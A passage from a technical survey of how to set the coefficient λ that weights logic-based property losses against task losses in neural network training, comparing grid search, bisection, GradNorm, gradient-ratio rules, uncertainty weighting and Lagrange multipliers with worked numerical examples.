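Most importantly, a poor λ can reverse the ranking of the logics. Gödel's "if A then B" should be a bad choice for training because its truth value does not change when A becomes slightly less true, so gradient descent can push B up but never push A down. With badly chosen coefficients, Gödel's logic could still beat logics that should do much better.

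Flinkow and colleagues apply this warning to their own table. On CIFAR-10, Kleene-Dienes reached a constraint accuracy of 72.94% and DL2 only 52.21%, at nearly the same prediction accuracy, although both treat "if A then B" as "not A, or B". They consider a poor λ the most likely cause. If they are right, DL2 scored low mostly because the search failed to find a good λ. In their 2024 comparison, they wrote that grid search was unlikely to find the best values and had made the earlier comparison less fair. They replaced it with GradNorm, which adjusts the coefficients during training based on gradient sizes.

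### The cost in training runs

The 2023 tables cover 23 combinations of dataset and logic. The listed grid has 14 non-zero values of λ for each combination and one baseline per dataset, which makes 325 full training runs. These would take about 37 hours on one graphics card at the speeds Flinkow and colleagues measured.

That takes little compute, but the networks were small and there was no counterexample search. In 2024, with a counterexample search and only 50 passes per run, all their experiments took almost 59 hours. Repeating them for 15 values of λ would have taken about five weeks. For one robustness rule on MNIST, Fischer and colleagues needed 866 seconds per pass on an older graphics card, so their 200 passes took about two days for a single λ.

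Searching for coefficients takes many more runs when there are several properties, each with its own coefficient. If the engineer tries every combination of 15 values per coefficient, two properties need 225 runs and three need 3,375. Tuning the coefficients one at a time takes fewer runs, but it is unreliable when the properties interact, because raising one coefficient may change the best value of another. An engineer can instead join the properties with "and" and use a single λ, but then how much each property counts depends on the scales that the logic happens to produce.

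A search that uses earlier results to choose the next value needs fewer runs. Ramirez and colleagues demonstrate this with a requirement that is not logical but has the same structure. They trained a classifier for handwritten digits that had to keep at most 50% of its connections active, and added c times the active share to the task loss. With c at 0.001 the network kept 84.5% of its connections, and with c at 1 it kept 25.3%, so the right value lay in between. They then used bisection, each time trying the midpoint of the remaining range on a logarithmic scale:

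- c = 0.032 gave 68.1%;
- c = 0.178 gave 54.2%;
- c = 0.422 gave 39.0%;
- c = 0.274 gave 46.9%;
- c = 0.221 gave 50.5%, within the one percentage point they allowed.

Hitting one target therefore takes seven full training runs. Training with a sparsity penalty took a little over eight minutes per run, so the search takes nearly an hour.

The example supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. They argue that overshooting the target reduces performance, but training accuracy was between 99.96% and 100% in all seven runs, including the one that kept only 25.3% of the connections. On those figures, an engineer who only needed to meet the limit could have stopped after the second run. The final network, at 50.5%, is slightly over the limit. Doing seven runs to land close to a particular level makes sense when even a small overshoot does harm, which it did not do here.

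Bisection also depends on the measured quantity moving in one direction as the coefficient rises. In this experiment the active share fell every time c rose, so each run showed which half of the range to discard. With the curves that Flinkow and colleagues found, the same procedure could discard the half that contains the best λ.

### How other studies chose their coefficients

Fischer and colleagues list a λ for every rule and dataset but do not explain how they chose them. λ ranges from 0.01 to 0.2 in their supervised experiments and is 0.6 for the group rule on partly labelled data. One of their rules is a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast the outputs may change as the input changes. Enforcing it around the training images with λ at 0.2 lowered prediction accuracy by 0.06 points on MNIST and by 11.69 points on Fashion-MNIST, even though the limit on Fashion-MNIST was looser. A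 smaller λ might have avoided much of that loss, but they report no other value. They set aside validation data, which is labelled data kept out of training and used to choose settings, in their experiments with few or no labels, but they describe none for the supervised experiments.

*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) documents the selection of λ much better. The semantic loss treats each output as the probability that one statement is true. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula is satisfied when the truth value of every statement is drawn at random using these probabilities. Two formulas with the same meaning always have the same loss so, unlike in DL2, rewriting a rule in an equivalent form cannot change which λ it needs.

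The best λ, chosen on validation data, varied a hundredfold between tasks. For classifying images with few labels, 0.005 was always the best or nearly the best of five values from 0.001 to 0.1. For predicting shortest paths on a small grid, the best of seven values was 0.5. For predicting how people rank types of sushi, a first search gave 0.1, which was then refined to 0.25.

Xu and colleagues gave a rival method, a penalty on uncertain predictions, the same amount of tuning. With 100 labelled digits, the semantic loss reached 98.38% accuracy, compared with 96.27% for the penalty and 78.46% for the baseline. They averaged these results over ten random starts, but could manage only one run on CIFAR-10. However, the validation set held 10,000 images, a hundred times the number of labelled training images. Someone who had only 100 labels could not choose λ this way, though the stability of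 the value 0.005 suggests that a value from a similar dataset would have worked.

Papers still vary in how carefully they choose the coefficient. *Prototype-Rule Neurosymbolic Regularization for Rank-Constrained Tensor Neural Networks under Label Scarcity* (2026) sets λ to 0.1 throughout, for four network sizes and with a single random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. It uses validation data to decide when to stop training, but not to choose λ. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) describes a more thorough procedure using Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next settings to try. Each search had at least 20 trials, scored on validation data, and the experiments used the same ten seeds throughout. The score measured only label accuracy, so a setting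 that satisfied the rules better scored no higher unless it also improved the labels.

A published sweep of coefficient values is more informative than a single well-chosen value. *Neuro-Symbolic Predictive Process Monitoring* (2025) includes a sweep for networks that predict how a process, such as a patient's treatment, will continue. The coefficient α is 1 for the baseline, and smaller values give the logic loss more influence. Rule satisfaction stayed close to perfect over a broad range of α, so by that measure alone, the choice of α would seem to matter little.

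Similarity to the real data was far more sensitive to α. On a set of hospital records with 30% noise, the baseline scored 68.1%. Training with the logic loss scored 74.5% at an α of 0.75, but only 54.9% at 0.25. A researcher who tried only one of these values would conclude either that the logic loss helps by about 6 points or that it hurts by about 13. With 10% noise, none of the ten values beat the baseline's 73.9%, so the best coefficient also depends on how noisy the data are.

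### Separating the logic from its tuning

A researcher has to rule out the search as the cause of a difference in results before attributing it to the logic. Each logic needs the same number of trials, over a range wide enough for its best λ to lie well inside it. The 2023 grid does not extend far enough at either end. The value chosen for Goguen was the largest tried, and the smallest non-zero value, 0.2, equals the largest that Fischer and colleagues used for DL2 in their supervised experiments. Values spaced by a roughly constant factor, such as 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, would cover a wider range with the same number of runs.

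Choosing the best result from a search tends to overstate performance, even when every method is searched equally. Suppose that all 15 values of λ were equally good, and that scores varied between runs in a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 15 would on average score 1.7 points above the true level. Flinkow and colleagues also reported the best of the last ten passes, which can inflate the score further.

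Choosing λ on validation data and measuring the result on test data removes only part of this advantage. A network that is good because of a lucky random start will also do well on the test data, even though neither the logical loss nor λ caused the improvement. Fixing λ and retraining from several new random starts corrects for this.

Comparing whole curves instead of single points also helps. On CIFAR-10, Goguen's constraint accuracy was 8 points higher than Reichenbach's, and its prediction accuracy was 4 points lower. Both results could lie on the same trade-off curve, and Reichenbach might match Goguen's accuracies with a larger λ. Plotting both accuracies for every λ would show whether one logic satisfies the rule more often at the same prediction accuracy.

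Results can depend heavily on the random seed. In their 2026 experiments, Flinkow and colleagues trained with five seeds and set λ from the sizes of the gradients. After DL2 training on MNIST, a verifier could prove one robustness rule for an average of 10.4% of the images, with a standard deviation of 21.6 percentage points. That average and spread could come from one run near 50% and four near zero, so a study with a single run might have reported either result.

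Some of the differences are too large for this variation alone to explain. For the rule that separates clothing from footwear, the verified share was 87.2% with QLL and 31.0% with DL2. That gap is more than five times its standard error, which is the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce. For the rule that a network reading dice must never predict two opposite faces at once, QLL averaged 14.7% and STL 10.6%. This gap was smaller than its standard error, so five seeds are too few to tell which logic is better.

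## Setting the coefficient from the size of the gradients

Searching for λ requires multiple full training runs. The alternative is to set λ during a single run, using the gradients of the two losses. A loss changes the parameters only through its gradient. If the property gradient is a thousand times as long as the task gradient, the property loss dominates training, and a coefficient of 0.001 makes the two contributions equal in size. A gradient's length is its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. We write ‖∇T‖ for the norm of the task gradient and ‖∇P‖ for the norm of the property gradient.

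### GradNorm

Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2018) proposed GradNorm, the best-known method of this kind, for networks that learn several tasks at once, such as estimating both the depth of a room and the angles of its surfaces from one photograph. GradNorm trains a coefficient for each loss alongside the network. In property-driven training, the property loss takes the place of a second task's loss, and λ is the property loss's coefficient divided by the task loss's coefficient.

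All coefficients start at 1. Each update then goes through five steps:

1. Multiply each loss by its coefficient, compute the norm of the resulting gradient, and average these norms over the losses.
2. Divide each loss by its value at the start of training, so that 0.5 means the loss has halved. Divide each of these ratios by their average to get r, which is above 1 for a loss that is falling more slowly than the others.
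3. Give each loss a target norm, equal to the average norm times r^α.
4. Add up the gaps between actual and target norms, and move the coefficients one gradient step in the direction that shrinks the sum. The targets count as constants here, because otherwise the coefficients could drift towards zero.
5. Rescale the coefficients so that they add up to the number of losses, which keeps GradNorm from changing the overall learning rate.

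The exponent α controls how much extra gradient a loss receives when it falls slowly. At α = 0, every loss gets the same gradient norm. Chen and colleagues set α to 0.12 for artificial tasks that differed mainly in scale, and to 1.5 for photographs of rooms, where the tasks had little in common.

The table shows one update for a ten-class network with α = 1.5. The numbers are invented, except 2.30, which is the cross-entropy of a network that gives all ten classes equal probability.

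| | Task loss | Property loss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the start | 2.30 | 0.40 |
| Loss now | 1.15 | 0.30 |
| Fraction remaining | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| r | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Gradient norm (average 1.25) | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Target norm | 0.89 | 1.64 |
| Coefficient after the gradient step | 0.950 | 1.013 |
| Coefficient after rescaling | 0.968 | 1.032 |

The the task gradient's norm is above its target, so the task coefficient has to fall and the property coefficient has to rise. Each coefficient changes by the step size, 0.025, times the norm of its loss's unweighted gradient. The task coefficient therefore falls by 0.025 × 2.00 = 0.05, and the property coefficient rises by 0.025 × 0.50 = 0.0125. After rescaling, λ has risen from 1 to about 1.07.

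If the losses and their gradients stayed the same, about twenty such updates would bring λ to around 7. The value comes from the approximate relation

λ ≈ (‖∇T‖/‖∇P‖) × (r of the property / r of the task)^α,

which here is 4 × 1.5^1.5, or 7.3. The first factor evens out the two norms, and the second favours whichever loss has made less progress. In this example the property's contribution ends up almost twice as long as the task's, so an update can raise the task loss when the two gradients conflict.

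### When the second loss comes from a rule

GradNorm works best when every loss starts above zero, stays there and can keep falling. A property loss may do none of these.

If a rule conflicts with the data, its loss may stop falling early. GradNorm then raises the rule's coefficient, as it would for any slow task. Chen and colleagues met this problem with labelled data, when a network for photographs of faces settled on the most common answer for glasses and head pose and learned nothing more about them. They warn that GradNorm tends to keep increasing the coefficients of such tasks. Rescaling keeps each of two coefficients below 2, but λ, their ratio, has no upper limit.

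Each training update uses a mini-batch, a small random sample of the data. When a DL2 rule holds on a whole mini-batch, the property loss and its gradient are both zero. The task's r is then 2, the average norm is half the task's norm, and the task's target is 2^α/2 times its current norm. With α at 1.5 this factor is 1.41, so GradNorm raises the task's coefficient and lowers λ, relaxing a rule that the network already satisfies. With α below 1 the factor is less than 1, and λ rises instead.

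The formula fails outright in two other cases. An untrained network whose outputs barely vary may satisfy a robustness rule from the start, which makes the initial loss zero and the ratio in step 2 undefined. A QLL loss drops below zero once the rule holds, so r can become negative, and a negative number has no real 1.5th power.

### The change from grid search to GradNorm

Flinkow and colleagues replaced grid search with GradNorm in 2024 to save time and compare the logics more fairly, and they expected each logic to perform close to its best. Talk slides from Maynooth University (2024) contain a stronger claim: "Better results than expensive grid search!"

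The evidence for that line comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained 100 networks on three vision tasks, each with random fixed coefficients. None performed as well as the network they trained with GradNorm. However, they compared the networks after 15,000 steps, although a full run took 80,000, and they had tuned α on the same kind of images. All three tasks had labels, so the experiment did not involve a logical property.

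The two studies by Flinkow and colleagues do not isolate the effect of GradNorm, because the 2024 study also added a counterexample search, Auto-PGD, that the 2023 study did not have. The 2024 study also used shorter runs and chose which result to report using constraint security instead of constraint accuracy. Flinkow and colleagues credit Auto-PGD and GradNorm together for making the differences between logics clearer. Separating their effects would take another set of runs with Auto-PGD and a fixed λ.

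GradNorm did not protect prediction accuracy in that study. On one CIFAR-10 rule, five of the eight logics finished below 20%, compared with 62.83% for the baseline. GradNorm also still needed tuning. Flinkow and colleagues list α among the many settings that make it difficult, "if not impossible", to say which logic is best in general. The example code in *A Framework for Property-driven Machine Learning in PyTorch* (Flinkow, 2025) sets α to 1.5, the value that worked well for photographs of rooms.

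### A fixed ratio between the two gradients

For their 2026 experiments, Flinkow and colleagues used a simpler rule:

λ = α × ‖∇T‖/‖∇P‖.

This α is a plain multiplier, unrelated to GradNorm's exponent. It was set to 0.5 for every logic and not tuned for individual logics.

Multiplying both sides by ‖∇P‖ gives λ‖∇P‖ = 0.5‖∇T‖. The property's contribution to each update is therefore half as long as the task's, and only the direction of the property gradient affects the update. Expressing a DL2 rule in percentages, which earlier shifted the required λ a hundredfold, now has no effect. For a single input, even squaring the property loss makes no difference, because the gradient still points the same way. This is an advantage when comparing logics whose losses have different scales.

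The effect on the task loss follows from the angle φ between the two gradients. For a small learning rate η,

change in task loss ≈ −η × ∇T · (∇T + λ∇P) = −η‖∇T‖² × (1 + 0.5 cos φ).

Since cos φ lies between −1 and 1, the last bracket lies between 0.5 and 1.5. With a small enough learning rate, every update therefore lowers the task loss at least half as fast as training on the task loss alone, even when the gradients point in opposite directions. If the curvature of the task loss never exceeds L, any learning rate below 4/(3L) is small enough to lower the task loss, compared with 2/L for training on the task loss alone.

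It also follows that training can stop only where the task gradient is zero, because the property's contribution is half as long as the task's and cannot cancel it. With a fixed λ, training can stop wherever the two contributions are equal and opposite, which is how it trades some accuracy for satisfaction of the property.

The property loss has no such protection:

change in property loss ≈ −η‖∇T‖‖∇P‖ × (cos φ + 0.5).

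This is negative only when the angle is less than 120 degrees. In a sharper conflict, the update makes the violation worse.

The one-parameter example is the extreme case. When θ is between 0.4 and 1, the task gradient is θ − 1 and the property gradient is 1, so λ = 0.5 × (1 − θ). The combined gradient is 0.5 × (θ − 1), and θ moves to 1 at half the usual speed. The final violation is 0.6, the same as without the property loss. λ falls from 0.3 to 0 as the violation grows. A fixed λ of 0.6 would have held θ at 0.4.

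No value of α makes θ converge to a compromise such as 0.7, which a fixed λ of 0.3 reaches. For any α below 1, θ still ends at 1. At α = 1, the two contributions cancel and θ stays where it is. For α above 1, θ moves to the boundary at 0.4.

The rule can leave a violation even when the goals do not conflict. Suppose that a second parameter, ψ, does not affect the task loss, and that the property requires ψ to be at most 0.4. Training starts at θ = 0 and ψ = 2. While θ moves to 1, ψ moves half as far, to 1.5. The task gradient is then zero, so λ is also zero, and ψ stops with a violation of 1.1. Any fixed λ above zero would bring ψ down to about 0.4 without raising the task loss. The formula protects accuracy but does not measure the size of the violation.

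### Mini-batches, AdamW and satisfied rules

These results assume exact gradients and plain gradient descent, but Flinkow and colleagues trained on mini-batches of 512 images (16 for the dice) and used AdamW, which adjusts the step for each parameter separately.

Training on mini-batches gives the property loss more influence. Near the minimum of the task loss, the task gradients of individual mini-batches point in different directions and largely cancel over time, but λ depends on their norms, which do not cancel. Suppose that in the one-parameter example half the mini-batches give a task gradient of θ − 1 + 0.4 and the other half θ − 1 − 0.4. At θ = 1 the task gradient averages zero, but its norm is always 0.4, so the property loss keeps pushing θ down with a force of 0.2. The two losses balance on average at θ = 0.8, or at θ = 0.5 if the noise is 1.0 instead of 0.4.

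Smaller mini-batches give noisier gradients, so under this formula the batch size also affects how strongly the rule acts. The noise may explain why the formula can still improve satisfaction in practice after the task loss has nearly levelled off. It also means that accuracy can fall, and on the clothing and footwear rule it was as much as three points below the baseline.

AdamW removes the guarantee in another way, because its first step moves every parameter by nearly the same amount, regardless of the size of its gradient. For example, suppose the task gradient is 1 for the first of ten parameters and 0.15 for each of the others. The property loss contributes 0 to the first and −0.18 to each of the others, so the norm of its contribution is about half that of the task gradient. The summed gradient is then 1 for the first parameter and −0.03 for each of the other nine. Plain gradient descent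 hardly moves those nine, and the task loss falls. AdamW moves them as far as the first, in the direction that raises the task loss. Their combined effect of 9 × 0.15 = 1.35 exceeds the gain of 1 from the first parameter, so the task loss rises. Later steps are less extreme because they use running averages of the gradients, but AdamW still rescales each parameter's update separately.

The third difficulty is that the formula divides by ‖∇P‖. Under DL2 or a fuzzy logic, ‖∇P‖ is zero when every example in the mini-batch satisfies the rule, which leaves λ undefined. When ‖∇P‖ is close to zero, λ becomes very large. If one image in 512 breaks the rule, the average property gradient is roughly 1/512 of that image's own gradient, and the larger λ offsets this. That single image then determines the property's entire contribution to the update, which has the same magnitude as if all 512 images broke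 the rule.

The published formula has no upper limit and no small constant in the denominator. Elsewhere in the paper, Flinkow and colleagues describe λ as lying between 0 and 1, but the formula gives a value above 1 whenever the property gradient is less than half as long as the task gradient. If the software enforces that range, logics with short gradients get less than the intended half.

QLL mostly avoids the problem because its gradient persists after the rule holds. The formula then keeps widening the margin as long as the task gradient is nonzero. Using the same α for every logic removes differences in scale, but it still doesn't treat the logics identically, because some stop producing a gradient and others never stop.

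### Uncertainty weighting

Computing gradient norms takes extra work, and some methods use only the values of the losses. The most common is uncertainty weighting, which Kendall, Gal and Cipolla introduced in 2017. It gives each loss L a trainable number σ and minimises the sum of

L/(2σ²) + log σ

over all the losses. The original justification treats labels as noisy measurements and σ as the amount of noise, so a noisier task counts for less. A logical rule is not a measurement, which leaves σ without a clear meaning there.

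Systems with rules nevertheless use GradNorm. *NeuroSymb-MRG* (2026) describes a system that writes radiology reports and can apply GradNorm to four losses, including one for fidelity to rules. The coefficients start at values chosen by hand, which GradNorm can optionally replace.

Setting the derivative with respect to σ to zero gives σ² = L, so the coefficient approaches 1/(2L). For a task loss T and a property loss P, this means λ = T/P, which grows without limit as the violation shrinks. In the one-parameter example, with σ always at its best value, training that starts just above θ = 0.6 ends at θ = 1 and training that starts just below it ends at θ = 0.4, because whichever loss gets close to zero first outweighs the other.

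Chen and colleagues saw a related problem in their experiments. As the losses fell, the coefficients grew too large too quickly. This acted like a rising learning rate, and training deteriorated after a fast start. *Residual SODAP* (2026), a paper on networks that learn from a changing stream of data, limits the coefficients to between about 0.0025 and 20 to prevent this kind of instability. A limit is essential with QLL because once the property loss is negative, making σ smaller lowers the sum indefinitely, so σ has no best value.

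### Loss balancing in physics-informed networks

A physics-informed network approximates the solution of a differential equation. Its total loss adds the error in the equation to the errors at the boundaries and at the starting time. These terms can differ greatly in magnitude because they have different physical units. *Multi-Objective Loss Balancing for Physics-Informed Deep Learning* (Bischof and Kraus, 2021) compares several ways of setting their coefficients.

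One of them, learning-rate annealing, closely resembles the gradient-ratio rule. It divides the largest entry of the equation's gradient by the average size of an entry in another term's gradient, then smooths the result, typically keeping 90% of the previous coefficient at each update. Bischof and Kraus point out that these coefficients can grow by several orders of magnitude and make training overshoot. They also object that when one loss has just dropped, the method scales its gradient back up, so the network may keep improving whatever is easiest. Both objections also apply to the gradient-ratio rule, which gives an almost satisfied property as large a gradient as a badly violated one.

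They object that GradNorm needs a separate backward pass for each loss and a second optimizer for the coefficients, with a learning rate and starting values that someone has to tune. They call this "exactly the problem we are actually trying to solve". On Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, 1,000 training steps took 3.7 seconds with fixed coefficients. GradNorm added 10.6 seconds, and learning-rate annealing added 3.5.

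Chen and colleagues had measured an increase of only about 5%, because they computed the norms for a single layer of the network. The extra computation is also a weaker objection when training includes a counterexample search, though the objection about tuning still applies. The 2026 experiments on logics used at least 20 search steps with several restarts, and each step needs its own backward pass, so one more pass adds relatively little.

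Two faster methods avoid gradient norms. SoftAdapt raises the coefficient of any term whose loss has grown relative to the others since the previous step. Bischof and Kraus's ReLoBRaLo uses the ratio of each loss to its previous value and occasionally, at random, to its value at the start. SoftAdapt and ReLoBRaLo added 0.4 and 0.6 seconds, respectively. *Per-Loss Adapters for Gradient Conflict in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, a 2026 study, still uses two older methods as baselines, GradNorm with α = 1.5 and uncertainty weighting.

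### Tests against a tuned fixed coefficient

Bischof and Kraus also searched for good fixed coefficients, which makes their experiments a useful test. The table gives the median validation error over four runs on Burgers' equation. In the forward problem the network solves the equation, and in the inverse problem it estimates the fluid's viscosity from data.

| Method | Forward problem, four losses | Inverse problem, two losses |
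|---|---|---|
| Fixed coefficients from grid search | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| GradNorm | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Learning-rate annealing | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| SoftAdapt | 8.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| ReLoBRaLo | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

GradNorm did worse than the fixed coefficients on both problems, which contradicts the idea that it generally matches a search. Learning-rate annealing did better on both. With only two losses, as there would be when training with a single property, the fixed coefficients were harder to improve on, and Bischof and Kraus note that finding them by hand took much less time.

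More recently, in *Keeping Score*, Shen and Kuusela (2026) trained networks to estimate how well different parameter values explain data from models of epidemics and spatial processes. They added a second loss for errors in the slope of that estimate and set its coefficient to the ratio of the two losses' gradient norms, which corresponds to an α of 1. The networks learned about as much from their training data as networks whose coefficients came from a grid search, with a small fraction of the search's computation. The search took so much computation that training on more data instead was at least three times as efficient.

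Shen and Kuusela also reduced the computation needed for the ratio by calculating it only once every 64 mini-batches and using a weighted average of the last 64 values in between. Averaging would also make λ jump less when a mini-batch contains almost no violations, though the average would still need protection against division by zero.

In both of these settings, a perfect network would minimize all the losses at once, because the exact solution of a differential equation satisfies its boundary conditions and the correct statistical estimate has the correct slope. When a robustness rule contradicts some labels, no network can minimize both the rule's loss and the task loss, so the results provide little evidence of how these methods behave when the conflict between losses can't be resolved.

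No published experiment appears to compare GradNorm, uncertainty weighting or the gradient-ratio rule with a well-tuned fixed λ on a logical loss. Flinkow and colleagues used GradNorm in 2024 and the ratio in 2026, but compared neither with a fixed λ under the same conditions. A check by Chen and colleagues could serve as a first step. They averaged each coefficient over a GradNorm run, then retrained the network with the coefficients fixed at those averages. The retrained network was about as accurate as the original on all three tasks for one of their two architectures, but clearly worse on two of the tasks for the other. The same check on a property loss would take one extra run per logic, and would show whether changing λ during training helps or whether GradNorm is mainly useful for finding a good constant.

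## Lagrange multipliers as coefficients that respond to violation

The gradient-ratio rule does not depend on how badly the network breaks the property, so training could stop at a violation of 1.1 that could have been removed without losing task accuracy. A Lagrange multiplier is a coefficient that is updated according to the violation. It rises while the network breaks the property and, in some versions, falls again once the network satisfies it.

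### From a constraint to a min-max problem

The method begins by restating the goal. Instead of adding two losses together, the engineer asks for the lowest task loss among the networks that satisfy the property:

minimise T(θ) subject to P(θ) ≤ ε.

As before, T is the task loss and P is the property loss. The tolerance ε is the amount of violation the engineer will allow. With a DL2 loss and ε = 0, the property has to hold exactly.

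Gradient descent needs a single loss, so the constraint has to become part of it. The Lagrangian does this:

L(θ, λ) = T(θ) + λ × (P(θ) − ε), with λ ≥ 0.

For a fixed λ this is the familiar total loss minus a constant, λε, which has no effect on the gradient. What changes is how λ gets its value. Imagine a game in which one player picks θ to make L small, and an opponent who has seen θ picks λ to make L large. If P(θ) is above ε, the bracket is positive and the opponent can push L as high as they like by raising λ. If P(θ) is below ε, the bracket is negative, so the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, which leaves only T(θ). The first player therefore has to avoid every θ that breaks the constraint, and picks the one with the lowest task loss from the rest. That is the original problem, now in the form

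min over θ of max over λ ≥ 0 of L(θ, λ).

Training can't follow this order literally, because the opponent's answer to any violation is an infinite λ. Practical methods reverse it. They start from some λ, train the network for that λ, and then correct λ. Write d(λ) for the lowest value that L can take at a given λ. This is the dual function, and its slope is P(θ) − ε, measured at the θ that minimises L. Raising λ slightly adds that much to L, and the small shift in θ that follows makes almost no difference because θ was already at a minimum. Climbing the dual function therefore takes one line:

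new λ = max(0, λ + dual step size × (P(θ) − ε)).

The dual step size sets how far λ moves in one update. The outer maximum stops λ from going below zero, where it would reward violations. If the dual step size is zero, λ stays at its starting value, so Ramirez and colleagues describe a fixed coefficient as a special case of this method.

### The one-parameter example with a multiplier

In the one-parameter example the Lagrangian is

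(θ − 1)²/2 + λ × (θ − 0.4),

which is smallest at θ = 1 − λ. The table shows a run that starts at λ = 0, uses a dual step size of 0.5, and minimises fully over θ after each update.

| Updates of λ | λ | θ | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.075 |
| Limit | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

Each update halves the violation, which drops below 0.001 after ten updates. With a dual step size of 0.05, λ converges to the same limit, but the violation takes about 125 updates to get below 0.001. That limit is 0.6, the slope of the task loss at the boundary, which an engineer using a fixed coefficient has to find or exceed by trial. The dual function is 0.6λ − λ²/2. It peaks at λ = 0.6 with a value of 0.18, which equals the task loss of the best θ that obeys the rule.

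Fully minimising a network's loss after every change in λ is impractical, so training usually alternates a descent step in θ with an ascent step in λ. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) calls this method, gradient descent-ascent, the standard scheme in constrained deep learning. It can oscillate because each update to one variable changes the objective for the other.

The scaling problems that affect λ also affect the dual step size. Expressing θ in percent multiplies the violation by 100 and divides the λ that balances it by 100, so reproducing the run in the table requires dividing the dual step size by 10,000. Switching from a fuzzy logic to DL2 may require an equally drastic change.

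Reversing the order of the game did not change the result in this example, but it can in others. In the cosine problem with ε = 0.6, the lowest permitted value of cos x is 0.8. For any λ, the Lagrangian cos x + λ(sin x − 0.6) is lowest at an end of the range of x, where it equals 1 − 0.6λ or 0.4λ. The largest value of this minimum over all λ is 0.4, at λ = 1, which leaves a gap of 0.4 between the reversed problem and the original. If the hinge max(sin x − 0.6, 0) replaces sin x − 0.6, the minimum reaches 0.8 once λ reaches 2, and the gap disappears.

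### Multipliers that can fall, and multipliers that cannot

But the hinge also prevents λ from decreasing when it is too high. Suppose λ starts at 1. With the signed violation θ − 0.4, θ goes to 0, the violation is −0.4, and λ drops to 0.8, then 0.7, then 0.65, approaching 0.6. With the hinge max(θ − 0.4, 0), θ goes to 0.4, the violation is zero, and λ stays at 1. A hinged violation is never negative, so λ is its starting value plus the dual step size times the sum of all violations so far.

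That is harmless in the example, where every λ above 0.6 gives the same θ. It matters more with mini-batches. If the signed violation alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 from one mini-batch to the next, signed updates cancel out. Hinged updates with a dual step size of 0.5 add 0.05 to λ every second mini-batch and never decrease it. Violations from the first minutes of training, when the network's outputs are close to random, also raise λ permanently.

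A tolerance lets the multiplier fall even with a hinge. Suppose the engineer allows a DL2 loss of up to 0.1, which moves the solution to θ = 0.5 and λ = 0.5. If λ starts at 1, the rule holds exactly, so the bracket is 0 − 0.1 and λ drops by 0.05 per update. After eight updates λ reaches 0.6, θ begins to rise, and λ settles towards 0.5. The fall is slow because a single update can lower λ by at most the dual step size times the tolerance ε, whereas a violation of 0.6 would raise it by 0.25. A stricter tolerance makes λ fall even more slowly relative to how fast it rises.

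QLL and STL losses go negative without any tolerance, and a multiplier corrects the problem they had with a fixed coefficient. With λ fixed at 1, QLL pushed θ down to 0, much further than the rule required. Multiplier updates would lower λ to 0.6 and bring θ back to 0.4, so the level in the formula would affect θ again.

Signed losses can also hide violations when a property has to hold for many inputs. If one image breaks the rule by 0.3 and another satisfies it with 0.3 to spare, the average violation is zero, and a multiplier λ on the average stops rising. Applying the hinge before averaging gives 0.15, so λ keeps rising. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) instead gives every training example its own multiplier. When there are too many constraints to store a multiplier for each, a second network can compute them, but *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* warns that if this network is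 too small, it effectively enforces averages again.

### One multiplier per rule

*A Primal-Dual Formulation for Deep Learning with Constraints* (Nandwani, Pathak and colleagues, 2019) uses the hinge and one multiplier per rule. Its rules concern the labels a network gives to words. For instance, a word tagged as an organisation must also be tagged as a noun or a preposition.

The method first turns each rule into a degree of truth g between 0 and 1, using the network's probabilities as the truth values of the individual statements. It can use either of two sets of operations. In Łukasiewicz's, the truth value of "A or B" is the sum of the truth values of A and B, capped at 1. In the other, it is the larger of the two values. The violation is 1 − g.

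Suppose the rule is that an organisation must be a noun or preposition, and the network gives "organisation" 0.7, "noun" 0.5 and "preposition" 0.1. With Łukasiewicz's operations, "noun or preposition" is 0.6 true and "not an organisation" is 0.3 true, so the rule is 0.9 true and the violation is 0.1. With the maximum, the rule is 0.5 true and the violation is 0.5. Łukasiewicz's capped sum counts the rule as fully satisfied once "noun or preposition" is at least as probable as "organisation". The maximum does so only when a probability is exactly 0 or 1, which a network of this kind approaches but never outputs, so some violation always remains and every update raises λ.

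With m examples and K rules, there are m × K constraints. Nandwani and colleagues apply the hinge to each constraint and, for each rule, sum the results over the examples. The sum for a rule is zero only if every example obeys it, so one multiplier per rule is enough. This multiplier has to be large enough for the example where the rule is hardest to enforce, but at the minimum its size doesn't affect the other examples, because the hinge is flat wherever the rule already holds.

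Training then runs as follows:

1. Set every λ to zero and train on the task loss alone for a warm-up period.
2. Take a mini-batch, measure each rule's total violation, multiply it by the dual step size and add the result to that rule's λ.
3. Train the network on the total loss for l steps, where l is 1 at first.
4. Increase l by a fixed number d.
5. Reduce the dual step size to its initial value divided by 1 + βt, where t counts the multiplier updates and β sets the speed of the decay.
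6. Return to step 2, and repeat until training converges.

The warm-up is especially useful for multipliers that cannot fall, because it stops them from accumulating the violations of an untrained network. l grows because a convergence theorem requires the network to learn ever faster relative to the multipliers. If d is 1, about 141 multiplier updates fit into the first 10,000 network steps after the warm-up, and the updates become steadily rarer. The shrinking dual step size slows λ further, but the step sizes have an unbounded sum, so a persistent violation can still push λ as high as needed.

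The algorithm can use unlabelled examples without being changed. They have no task loss, but the network's outputs for them can still break a rule, so they contribute only to the second term.

The engineer no longer chooses λ, but now has to choose the length of the warm-up, d, β and the initial dual step size.

### Three language tasks

Nandwani and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, mostly with small training sets.

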